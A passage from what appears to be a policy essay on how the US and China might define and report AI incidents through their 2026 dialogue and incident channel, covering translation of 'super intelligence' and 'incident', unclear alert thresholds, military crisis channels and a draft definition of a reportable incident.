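Sisson's scheme uses risk, volume and time to help governments decide what to prevent first. Risk is the probability of a crisis multiplied by its seriousness, volume is the number of foreseeable ways it could happen, and time is how soon the technology will be ready for use. Sisson concedes that no accepted method exists for estimating the probabilities. These criteria are of little use for reporting, because once a boat has left its patrol area, the probability that it would do so no longer matters. Planners and duty officers therefore need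 separate lists.

Sun suggests recording errors in more detail. A log would classify errors that people can understand, such as flawed algorithms, bad data or a disconnected sensor, by type and impact. Regular reports would track cases where a system's decisions diverged sharply from what people expected and nobody could explain why. These records could supply the facts for a message and show over time which categories the two forces need.

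Sun argues that even the most sophisticated taxonomy will not keep the peace without political trust, strategic stability and legal norms. That is surely right, but a shared incident form has a smaller purpose, which is to help an officer understand a message from a government the officer does not trust. The officer can then decide how much of it to believe.

### The official dialogue and incident channel

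The two governments began to build something like this in 2026. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open an official AI dialogue. Xiao called at the time for "dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks" and for ways to communicate about AI incidents. In September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York, where the two sides agreed to continue talking and discussed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

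During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel but gave them different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The next exchange was to take place "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

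"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. This was the only change of vocabulary the White House announced, and the term does not appear in the Chinese announcement or in *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's report.

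The new name could cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass human abilities. If an American official reported an "SI incident" in which a faulty navigation program left a boat lost, an interpreter might say 超级智能事件 ("superintelligence incident"), and the Chinese listener could imagine something far more alarming. The interpreter should say 人工智能事件 ("AI incident"), the term in Caixin's headline about the channel.

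事件, the second half of that term, is a good match for "incident" because both words cover accidents and deliberate acts, whereas 事故 means an accident. A government can therefore report a 事件 before it knows whether anyone meant it to happen.

Neither government has publicly defined which incidents the channel covers. Stan noted that the White House fact sheet left this open, and ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the Chinese statement as one page and light on details. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents and a dialogue that would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert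 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the threshold for an alert was still unclear and that neither side had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November about the understanding reached in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions, but that principle doesn't define any terms. No public document shows the governments adopting an entry from either glossary or any part of Kahl's taxonomy.

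Washington may resist going much further. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". A short definition of a reportable incident would hardly amount to global governance, since each government would still decide what to do about its own systems.

It is also unclear which channel would handle a military incident. Bessent's description suggests that the AI channel is mainly for advanced models, and the two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The runaway boat could fall under either arrangement. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels, including the defence telephone link and the regular talks on maritime safety, to cover military AI in the physical world. This makes sense, because the officers who use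 those channels already know how to describe a boat's position and course. The officers would still need a rule for incidents that start in a computer network and end up affecting a ship.

A simple definition might cover any event in which an AI system harms, or may soon harm, people, computers or property in the other country without its operator intending it. This would include the boat and a program that spreads by accident, and it would avoid the dispute over "loss of control". But it would leave out a terrorist who uses a model to attack a power station, because the terrorist is the operator and intends the harm. Bessent said in May that the purpose of the talks was to keep powerful models from such people. To cover their attacks, the definition would have to refer to what the developer or the government intended, and the two sides would then have to agree on whose intentions count when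 anyone can download the model.
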